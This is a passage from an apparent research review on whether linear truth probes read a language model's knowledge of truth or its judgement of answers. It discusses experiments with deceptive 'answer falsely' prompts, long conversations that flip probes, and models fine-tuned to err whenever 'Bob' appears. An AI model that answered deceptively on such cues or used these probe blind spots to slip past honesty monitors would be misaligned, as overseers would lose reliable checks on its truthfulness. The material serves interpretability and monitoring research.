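| Are you a large language model? | Yes | 3.0, −2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0 |
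| Margin | | | 8.0 | | −1.0 |

A conversation that lowers every score equally doesn't change the margin, because the shift cancels within each question. A general preference for "Yes" cancels too, because adding 1 to every "Yes" score would lower the first difference and raise the second by the same amount.

However, a negative margin does not always mean an inversion. After the invented conversation, the probe still gets the second question right, and the AUROC of the four scores is exactly 0.5. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also plot the scores of true and false answers separately, and these plots show clear inversions in both conversations.

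### Opposite day

In the main test of instructions to answer falsely, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant plays along by replying that it is not opposite day and that it will not do this. Two examples follow. In one, the assistant says that the Earth is larger than the sun.

The probe separated true from false answers cleanly on an empty prompt. The instruction greatly weakened the separation, and the two examples then reversed it. The separation also reversed for a probe on ethical questions. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe and the model's answers changed together.

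Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which answer the model treats as correct behaviour, which in ordinary prompts is the true answer. Von Klinski and colleagues provide further evidence for this explanation from a test that doesn't ask for falsehoods. They asked simple sums such as 7 + 6, required the answer in square brackets, and compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe fitted on plain statements about cities and translations had an AUROC of only 0.050 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.070 on Llama 3.3 70B, meaning it almost always gave the wrong answer in the required format the higher score. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.514 on Gemma 4 31B, which is near chance, so the effect does not occur in every model.

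### Separate probes for honest and deceptive prompts

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts. The truthful prompt describes an honest assistant and asks it to assess a statement correctly. The deceptive prompt describes a dishonest assistant and asks it to assess the statement incorrectly, and the neutral prompt does neither. They probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the model answers "True" or "False".

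Under the deceptive prompt, the two models mostly obeyed on simple affirmative statements, with answers that matched the truth only 10% and 16% of the time, compared with 32% and 44% on negated statements. Llama-3.1-70B still gave the true answer to 60% of the affirmative statements and Mistral-7B to 92%, although Long and colleagues write that all the models they tried readily follow the deceptive instruction.

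New probes were fitted for each prompt and layer to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. With the two-direction method from *Truth is Universal*, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 86% for the neutral prompt, 84% for the truthful one and 80% for the deceptive one.

Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves its factual signal and that later layers only select the opposite word. They argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, but they fitted a separate boundary for each prompt. Even if one boundary did predict the instructed answer under all three, it would have to label true statements false under the deceptive prompt, whereas a preserved truth direction would still label them true.

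Long and colleagues' result shows that the deceptive instruction doesn't erase the information about whether a statement is true. Under that prompt, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so swapping the labels turns a probe for one into an equally accurate probe for the other. To find out whether the truth direction reverses, they would have had to take the probe trained under the neutral prompt and apply it, without retraining, under the deceptive one.

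Their other main measurement has a similar limitation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few of many thousands of features, and compared the average features under each prompt. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close at every layer (cosine similarity above 0.95), while the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

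These averages combine true and false statements. Suppose that under prompt $r$ the activation is

$$x \approx \mu_r + \tau\,g_r$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. With equal numbers of each, the average is $\mu_r$ and the truth direction $g_r$ cancels. A complete reversal of $g_r$ would leave the average unchanged, while words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" could shift it without affecting $g_r$. The argument is only approximate for the features, which are not a linear function of the activation, but it shows that a large shift is weak evidence that the truth direction has reversed. The two features that changed most in each layer may simply detect the deceptive instruction.

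### Asking for a verdict changes the direction

An instruction can also change what a probe learns even if it doesn't ask for a false answer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and to the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular. Differently worded requests for a verdict gave similar directions.

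Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements, then applied them unchanged to prompts that asked for a verdict. The probes for simple and negated facts lost much of their accuracy at particular layers. Some transfers between different kinds of statement improved when the training and test prompts both asked for a verdict. For example, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements were bare, but had a mean AUROC of 0.96 when every prompt asked for a verdict.

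Their controls suggest that much of the rotation comes from the model being about to answer. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question gave directions close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" gave directions with low similarity to those for bare statements, though not as low as with the real question. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. When the prompt includes both the question and "Answer:", the statement's truth and the coming answer have the same label at the last token, so the probe could be learning either one. Instructions to answer falsely would have separated the two, but Poulis and colleagues did not test them.

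### Adding false-answer instructions to the fitting data

After the opposite-day experiment, Lampinen and colleagues refitted their probe on the general questions under both the empty prompt and the opposite-day prompt, labelling the true answer true in both. Neither whether an answer followed the instructions nor whether the model was likely to give it could then consistently predict the label across the two prompts.

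Von Klinski and colleagues made a similar repair, and report how much it helps. They began with true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, written as assistant replies. They then added "forced-opposite" questions about chemical symbols, with a system prompt such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" where the right answer is "Yes". The table gives AUROCs on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used:

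| Test | Without forced-opposite questions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| True and false answers under the same character's prompt | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| The false answer is more likely | 0.836 | 1.000 |
| The character privately believes the false answer | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Only the false answer has the required format | 0.035 | 0.988 |

The improvement doesn't depend on the chemistry topic. On Llama 3.3 70B, forced-opposite questions about cities and translations worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.975 under the character's prompt, compared with 0.976 for the full version. On Gemma 4 31B, the full version scored 0.988.

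The third test gives the model a role without instructing it to answer falsely. The system prompt says that the model is playing Nora, who thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The unrepaired probe ranked Nora's answer above the right one every time. The repaired probe almost never did, although its fitting data contained no personas.

The second test resembles a longer opposite day, with 16 earlier rounds in which the assistant mostly earns points for false answers. The perfect score on this test is less convincing than it looks, because every question comes with a line that gives the correct "factual assessment". A probe that followed this asserted label would pass without any information of its own about the truth.

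The 0.900 is also an average over 15 characters. The repaired probe scored 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard and 0.843 for a life coach who believes that thoughts shape reality. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds are entangled with facts about the real one. Still, the probe did not invert for any character. Apart from the test with the point system, all these tests consist of a prompt and a single final answer to score.

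### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues applied their repaired probe after two longer conversations. One is part of a published exchange with a different model about whether it is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. They replayed both to Gemma as if Gemma had written the assistant's side, then asked the questions. The next table shows the accuracy of Gemma's own answers:

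| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The repaired probe's margins changed in the same way as the answers. They stayed roughly constant for general questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Fitting the probe with opposite-day examples did not prevent this inversion, and a probe fitted without them gave similar results.

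Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these conversations, which partly explains the steady margins on those questions. They did not select for the inversion on the topic questions, which appears once the probe becomes reliable, at around layers 24 to 26, and persists through the later layers.

CCS, the label-free method, was even less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general questions with an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance on both general questions and topic questions.

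Replaying another model's words might seem artificial, so Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The margins for consciousness questions reversed in much the same way.

Model size mattered more. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, while the 4B model showed little reliable change, possibly because it makes less use of a long context. Lampinen and colleagues could not test the conversations on Qwen3 14B, because it was right on only 52.2% of the consciousness questions even with an empty prompt.

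### Arguments, corrections and stories

Lampinen and colleagues tested how quickly the margins can change by replaying an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma processed both sides as its own. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions substantially back towards the true answers, but not above zero. The margin for general questions fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a smaller margin does not always mean worse answers.

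The margins changed much less when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. In both stories, the assistant made false or unproven claims, so such claims are not enough to reverse the probe when the prompt clearly presents them as fiction. The stories and conversations also differ in wording and detail, so the fictional framing may not explain the whole difference in effect.

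### Steering after a conversation

A conversation can also change how steering along a direction affects the model's answers. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". On an empty prompt, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No". The effect on consciousness questions did not reverse after the consciousness conversation.

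The chakras result would make sense if the model still computed the true answer and then gave the opposite, as on opposite day, but the steering experiment doesn't show this. It also doesn't test whether the direction behind the margins affects answers, because the probe reads a later token. In practice, the experiment suggests only that an intervention that makes a model more truthful on short prompts could make it less truthful in a long conversation.

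### Questions without an agreed answer

Whether language models have experiences is unsettled. Lampinen and colleagues count denial as the factual answer, and Gemma mostly denied having experiences at the start. On these questions, a negative margin shows that the probe now gives higher scores to the answers it scored lower on an empty prompt, not that it has become wrong.

This affects two of the most interesting results, the repeat with Gemma's own replies and the two-sided argument, because both concern consciousness. They are good evidence that the scores move, but they can't show that the scores move away from the truth. The problem doesn't affect opposite day, the chakras conversation (including its correction and steering tests), or the story about the sun. Lampinen and colleagues included chakras because they expected the answers to be less ambiguous. The identity questions also have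 clear answers, and Gemma's accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the assistant calls itself a god.

### Belief, role or fitting answer

One explanation for the inversion on chakras is that Gemma came to believe the claims. Its steady answers on general facts don't count against this, since a person can start believing in chakras without changing their mind about sound in space. The speed of the changes is a better objection, because if belief means something stable, a model that switches sides with each message in an argument is not changing its beliefs each time. The correction exchange is also evidence against a change in belief, though less clearly, because the assistant's criticism also tells the model which earlier claims were wrong.

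Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role. This explains the argument, and why a story has less effect than a conversation in which the assistant makes the claims itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives independent evidence that conversations can shift a model's role without any instruction. It measures how close a model's activations are to those of its default assistant character. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed close when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in philosophical discussions about AI and in therapy-like conversations. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close a model was, which would fit the rapid swings in the argument.

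But a role alone doesn't usually invert a truth probe. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, and the model always identified itself as the character. A frozen probe scored false claims that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, only slightly higher than falsehoods the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the assistant's. This is unlikely to explain their different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with a scoring method that uses the assistant's turn. The repaired probe of von Klinski and colleagues also stayed well above chance with characters, on the same Gemma model.

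A long conversation contains a record of the assistant making the claims, which these character prompts mostly lack. The probe may therefore be detecting which answer fits what the assistant has said so far. This explanation assumes the least, because it requires neither a change of belief nor a lasting change of character, and it fits the close match between the margins and Gemma's own answers. The failed repair rules out the simplest version, in which the model uses one direction for "the answer expected here" in every context, because the opposite-day examples should then have taught the probe to ignore that direction. In a long conversation, the model must either represent the expected answer along a different direction or change how it represents the truth of the claims.

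Refitting a probe inside the chakras conversation would not settle this, because Gemma's answers there are always the opposite of the true ones, so a probe could learn to predict either. A better experiment would fit the probe on topic questions before and after several conversations, then test it on a conversation it had not seen. If the probe still inverted, adding more examples would look like a less promising fix.

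*The Assistant Axis* also offers a way to test the role explanation. Its method, activation capping, keeps a model's activations from drifting too far from those of the default assistant without changing the conversation's text. If capping made the chakra margin positive again, the inversion would depend on the role the model had taken on, not only on the text.

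## Correct answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses

A truth probe can track the model's judgement of an answer instead of the answer's correctness, even when the prompt neither asserts a false answer nor asks for one. Models often misjudge their own answers, but when they judge correctly, a probe that predicts their judgement looks the same as one that detects truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four chat models on cases where the model's judgement was wrong. Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones mostly matched that judgement.

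### Four kinds of answer

Lu gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. For each model, Lu kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and drew one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

In a separate turn, Lu then asked the model "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The self-judgement is the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" together. The model endorses an answer if this is at least 0.7 and rejects it if it is at most 0.3. Lu discarded a pair if either verdict fell in between. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-7B on the film questions:

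| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A: 769 | B: 143 |
| Wrong answer | C: 370 | D: 542 |

In cells B and C, the model's judgement of an answer conflicts with whether the answer is correct. In Lu's example, a model says that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorses this wrong answer, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.86. A probe that tracks correctness should score rejected right answers above endorsed wrong ones, and a probe that tracks the model's self-judgement should do the opposite.

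Lu read the activations at the last token of the answer, before the judgement question appears. After that question, the activations would largely encode the upcoming "Yes" or "No", so finding the verdict there would be unsurprising. A probe that predicts the verdict from the answer's last token must use information already present when the model finished answering.

### Three directions from four averages

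Let $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_D$ be the average activations in the four cells. Lu defines a mixed direction, a self-judgement direction and a correctness direction:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The self-judgement direction is the average of two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one among right answers and one among wrong answers. The correctness direction is likewise the average of two differences between right and wrong answers, one among endorsed answers and one among rejected answers. The mixed direction is the sum of the two.

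To see what each direction contains, let $o$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let $s$ be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one, and suppose

$$x \approx \mu + o\,t + s\,j + os\,k$$

where $t$ carries correctness, $j$ carries self-judgement and $k$ carries any interaction. Substituting the four averages gives $W_{\text{judge}} = 2j$, $W_{\text{correct}} = 2t$ and $W_{\text{mix}} = 2t + 2j$. On the mixed direction, endorsed wrong answers outscore rejected right ones by an average of

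$$(2t + 2j)^\top(2j - 2t) = 4\big(\lVert j\rVert^2 - \lVert t\rVert^2\big)$$

so the mixed direction sides with the verdict whenever $j$ is longer than $t$.

Most researchers would not select answers by verdict at all. They would subtract the average over all wrong answers from the average over all right ones. This correctness-only contrast can still follow self-judgement, because models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks correctness and the second, which varies more, tracks the verdict:

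| Answer | Number | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | 8 | (1, 3) | 9.2 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | (1, −3) | −5.2 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 4 | (−1, 3) | 5.2 |
| Wrong, rejected | 6 | (−1, −3) | −9.2 |

The right answers average (1, 1.8) and the wrong ones (−1, −0.6), so the contrast is (2, 2.4). The contrast has an AUROC of 0.92 for correctness over all 20 answers, but it ranks the wrong answer above the right one in every conflict pair.

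In general, if the model endorses a share $e_R$ of right answers and $e_W$ of wrong ones, the contrast is $2t + 2(e_R - e_W)\,j$, leaving out the interaction. If $t$ and $j$ are perpendicular, it sides with the verdict when

$$(e_R - e_W)\,\lVert j\rVert^2 > \lVert t\rVert^2$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on films, $e_R - e_W$ is 0.44, so $j$ would have to be about 1.5 times as long as $t$. Conflict cases make up between a quarter and just under half of Lu's fitting data, but fitting a probe by difference of means doesn't penalise it for misranking them. Logistic regression does, and in the example above it could separate the answers perfectly using the first coordinate. Lu tested only difference-of-means probes, so the results may not hold for other linear probes.

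### Eight transfers between mathematics and films

Lu fitted each direction on one subject, froze it, and applied it to the conflict cases from the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Correctness-only contrast: endorsed wrong above rejected right | Self-judgement direction: endorsed above rejected | Correctness direction: right above wrong |
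|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
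| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

Lu fitted the correctness direction without using any verdicts, yet in all eight transfers it ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers the model had rejected. The self-judgement direction transferred every time. For OLMo from films to mathematics, the correctness direction's confidence interval includes 0.5.

Despite these inversions, the correctness direction still tracks correctness. Lu also analysed all four cells together, comparing only answers to the same question. With the verdict held fixed, right answers scored higher along the transferred correctness direction, with standardised coefficients of 0.098 to 0.226. But the coefficients for self-judgement were at least twice as large, from 0.347 to 0.685. On conflict cases the two effects oppose each other, and the scores follow self-judgement because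 its effect is larger.

The correctness and self-judgement directions are also less distinct than their names suggest. In the conflict cases, the model rejects every right answer and endorses every wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness is the same as 0.785 for self-judgement. In Qwen2.5-14B, the "correctness" direction therefore predicts the verdict about as well as the self-judgement direction does. For each transfer, Lu subtracts the AUROC in the last column from the one beside it and gets differences between 0.138 and 0.761. Two identical directions that both followed the verdict would also produce a positive difference. A positive difference therefore shows that the directions follow the verdict on average, but not that the model has a self-judgement signal that transfers and a separate correctness signal that doesn't.

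The correctness direction also inverted in seven of eight cases on held-out questions from the subject used to fit it, with AUROCs of 0.219 to 0.483. Under the formula above, its average score for rejected right answers minus its average for endorsed wrong answers is $4(\lVert t\rVert^2 - t^\top j)$, which is negative only if $t$ points partly along $j$.

This overlap may arise because the endorsed and rejected labels discard how strong the verdict was. If a model gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.99 for endorsed right answers and 0.80 for endorsed wrong ones, subtracting one group from the other would leave some self-judgement in the correctness direction. The pattern persisted when Lu varied the threshold for a confident verdict between 0.5 and 0.8, but varying the threshold doesn't control for the strength of the verdict among the answers that remain.

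The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where the correctness direction ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693 and the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.652. Llama's activations can therefore separate right from wrong answers to mathematics problems even when its verdict is wrong. On films, the same kind of direction tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.222. Length may account for some of the exception, since the two kinds of conflict case in the mathematics set differ in length by 1.2 standard deviations.

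### Likelihood, length and unfamiliar tasks

Marks and Tegmark's "likely" texts tested whether probes follow the probability of the text. They could be doing so here too, because a model may endorse whatever answer it assigns a high probability. Probability can't explain the results on the film questions, where the answer's average log probability tended to be higher for the rejected right answers than for the endorsed wrong ones in all four models (AUROCs of 0.546 to 0.692). On mathematics it tended to be higher for the endorsed wrong answers, most strongly in OLMo (0.768).

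Lu used a regression to predict each probe score from the answer's log probability and length, then subtracted the prediction. All eight differences between the directions' AUROCs stayed positive, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751. The films-to-mathematics difference in OLMo fell the most, from 0.334 to 0.180, so likelihood and length may explain nearly half of that result. Every difference also stayed positive when Lu matched the conflict cases on the combined length of question and answer, with a minimum of 0.198. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels gave average differences of about zero.

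Lu then applied the frozen directions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and to TruthfulQA questions with two options. Instead of letting the model answer, Lu inserted each option's letter as the assistant's reply and asked the model for a verdict on it. In all 16 combinations of model, fitting subject and test set, the self-judgement direction predicted the verdict better than chance (0.544 to 0.823), and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 at predicting correctness (0.206 to 0.487). Controlling for the letter and its likelihood removed the effect in only one combination, OLMo with directions fitted on films and tested on TruthfulQA.

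A probe might also be detecting a general readiness to say "Yes". To test this, Lu asked the models to reply "X" for correct and "Y" for incorrect, then reversed the letters and averaged the results. All 16 differences remained positive, but the confidence intervals included zero for four of them, which came from sets with only 13 or 4 rejected right answers. The directions still came from the original "Yes" and "No" verdicts.

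### Belief, fluency or commitment

Lu's selection of questions makes it hard to establish that truth probes read what a model believes rather than what is true. The sample includes only questions that the model has answered both correctly and incorrectly. Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a default belief only if the model gave it consistently, a test that most of Lu's questions would probably fail. The sample also excludes every pair with an unsure verdict, and contains about 3% to 16% of the film questions and 7% to 43% of the mathematics problems, depending on the model. It can't show how often probes disagree with the truth in ordinary use, or how they behave on questions the model always answers the same way.

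The verdicts also seem to partly reflect a tendency to favor one reply. In the mathematics sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of the answers it judged and the larger Qwen2.5-14B only 28%, although half of the answers in each sample are right. Changing the reply format to "X" and "Y" changed which answers OLMo endorsed. On TruthfulQA, the number of right answers it confidently rejected fell from 448 to 102, while the number of wrong answers it confidently endorsed rose from 84 to 318. Some of this may be because the new format made different verdicts confident enough to count, but a stable belief should not depend so much on the reply format.

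*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) finds that a model's verdicts can depend on which word stands for "correct". Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels at 0.479, near chance, when "No" meant correct, and at 0.754 when "0" did. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.802 with "No" and 0.838 with "0", so the problem is much smaller in some models. A single "Yes" or "No" can therefore reflect both the model's judgment of the answer and its ability to handle the reply format.

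Lu suggests that a model's judgement of its own answer could depend on evidence for the answer, familiarity, fluency or a policy about how to respond. The likelihood control addresses one form of fluency, the average probability of the words, but a familiar name or an orderly calculation could still raise both the probe's score and the chance that the model answers "Yes".

Lu's verdict could also measure whether the model will stand by its answer. Tran's frozen probe followed the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept under questioning. Tran also describes related work by Kumaran in which models answered, stated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, and steering along a direction for stated confidence changed how often models abstained.

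A model's judgement of its own answer should be easier to find in its hidden states than the answer's correctness, because the model produces that judgement, whatever causes it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about refusal. It points out that refusing is a decision the model makes, so something inside the model must encode it, whereas correctness is a relation between an answer and the world that the model need not represent. In the paper's tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt.

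### A shared axis of value and assent

If probes track whether the model assents to an answer, the same direction might appear in judgements unrelated to truth. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction by asking Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They took the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, it accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

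They derived a second axis in the same way from claims about alphabetical order, such as that "a" comes before "b". The same items' scores along the two axes correlated at 0.995, but the similarity of the axes themselves was only 0.640, and it ranged from 0.382 to 0.804 across eight models. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that supporting a policy and accepting a fact are the same thing inside the model. Ying and colleagues showed with their Mahalanobis cosine that different directions can still give nearly the same scores.

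On the alphabet claims, scores along the axis predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of eight models. In Gemma-2-9B, whose answers were right 51% of the time, the AUROC was 1.000 for its answers and 0.706 for the truth. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, with AUROCs of 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth. These figures are weaker evidence than those from the later transfers, because Lu and colleagues read the last token of the judgement prompt, where the model is about to output its verdict.

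Their steering experiments provide evidence that the later study lacks. Pushing activations along the axis derived from the value statements made the models judge headlines as more positive and changed their answers to factual questions. Steering affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so it did not simply favour the first or second option. Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning changed along with its answer. It defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by writing that "i" comes before "h".

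The axis therefore influences verdicts on both values and facts, even when the push is away from the truth. It is a plausible source of the self-judgement signal that transfers between mathematics and films. However, Lu neither compares the self-judgement direction with this axis nor steers along it, so the two could be different.

### Hidden states against outputs

If a truth probe mostly follows the model's verdict, it may add little to asking the model. Before Lu's experiment, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had compared linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 71.0% on a set of true and false claims, against 50.4% for the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches, the probe's accuracy was 62.5% and the model's was 61.8%.

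Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements arose where the probe or the model had low confidence, although some researchers had likened such gaps to lying. Confident contradictions were common only on the set of true and false claims. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none. After GPT2-XL was trained on true question-answer pairs, its own answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets.

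How researchers obtain the model's answer matters just as much. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference of means from 50 labelled questions and used it to choose among multiple-choice options. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 48% to 80%. The paper concluded that the model contained more information about correctness than it used.

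The 48% came from a method that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. It adds each option to the question separately and compares the log probabilities, so the options never appear together in the prompt. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter, which is closer to asking it the question. Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their baseline for multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain could be information that lettered scoring would have elicited from the models.

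Their largest gains, 38 to 52 percentage points, were on TruthfulQA. The direction used there was fitted on TruthfulQA examples, whose right answers tend to be more cautious than the wrong ones, so it could reflect the style of the answers. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted on the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA.

The best evidence that activations contain more information than outputs reveal comes from a study with a stricter baseline. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, then compared how often different scoring methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A linear probe did better than both the answer's likelihood and the probability the model gave to "True" when judging the answer. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%,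 ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe that only copied the model's self-judgement could not have done this. But Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, while Lu tested each direction on a different subject. The two results are compatible if activations contain some information about correctness that is specific to a kind of question, and the signal that carries over to new subjects mostly follows the model's verdict. Llama's correctness direction fits this account, since it worked on mathematics but inverted on films.

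Some of the information specific to a kind of question may not concern the model's own answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the activations of one model reading a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. This generally worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, partly because models are both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions. On the rest, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. These probes used activations from the question alone, so unlike Gekhman and colleagues' probe, they could not assess a particular answer.

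A probe should also predict correctness better than agreement among repeated answers does. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read the activations before the final answer added nothing measurable to a baseline that included this agreement. When all the samples agreed, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

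A model's outputs are less accurate when it judges events than when it answers questions. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's last action took effect, when a written record may falsely say it did. Linear probes detected failures with AUROCs of 0.77 to 1.00. On phone tasks, the hardest test, they beat the models' own scores and a text-only baseline, even for apps absent from the fitting data. The paper still recommends fitting the detector on labelled examples from the agent it will monitor, because probes fitted on mismatched synthetic examples fell short.

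## A game in which the true answer and the required answer differ

Lu's conflict cases depended on which answers each model happened to misjudge. Researchers can also create conflict cases on purpose by setting a condition under which a model answers falsely.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 datasets to fine-tune models to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice". They fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts alone, then applied them unchanged to Bob's.

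The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's outputs scored 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.83 for Bob. The probe recovered only 75% when Bob's questions were harder than those used to fit it. Harder questions are a more realistic test, because people would most want such a probe for answers they cannot check themselves.

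Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer at which a probe is informative. They also noted that the correct answer and the model's output agree on Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted to those prompts could track either one.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the test on eleven tasks with two models of about 3 billion parameters, a transformer and Mamba. Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. Difference-of-means probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones averaged 0.75 in the transformer and 0.78 in Mamba.

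These averages include tasks where there was little to recover. On the capitals task, Mamba's own outputs scored 0.91 for both Alice and Bob. The tasks where its outputs inverted for Bob are better evidence:

| Task | Mamba's outputs for Alice | Mamba's outputs for Bob | Probe fitted on Alice, tested on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

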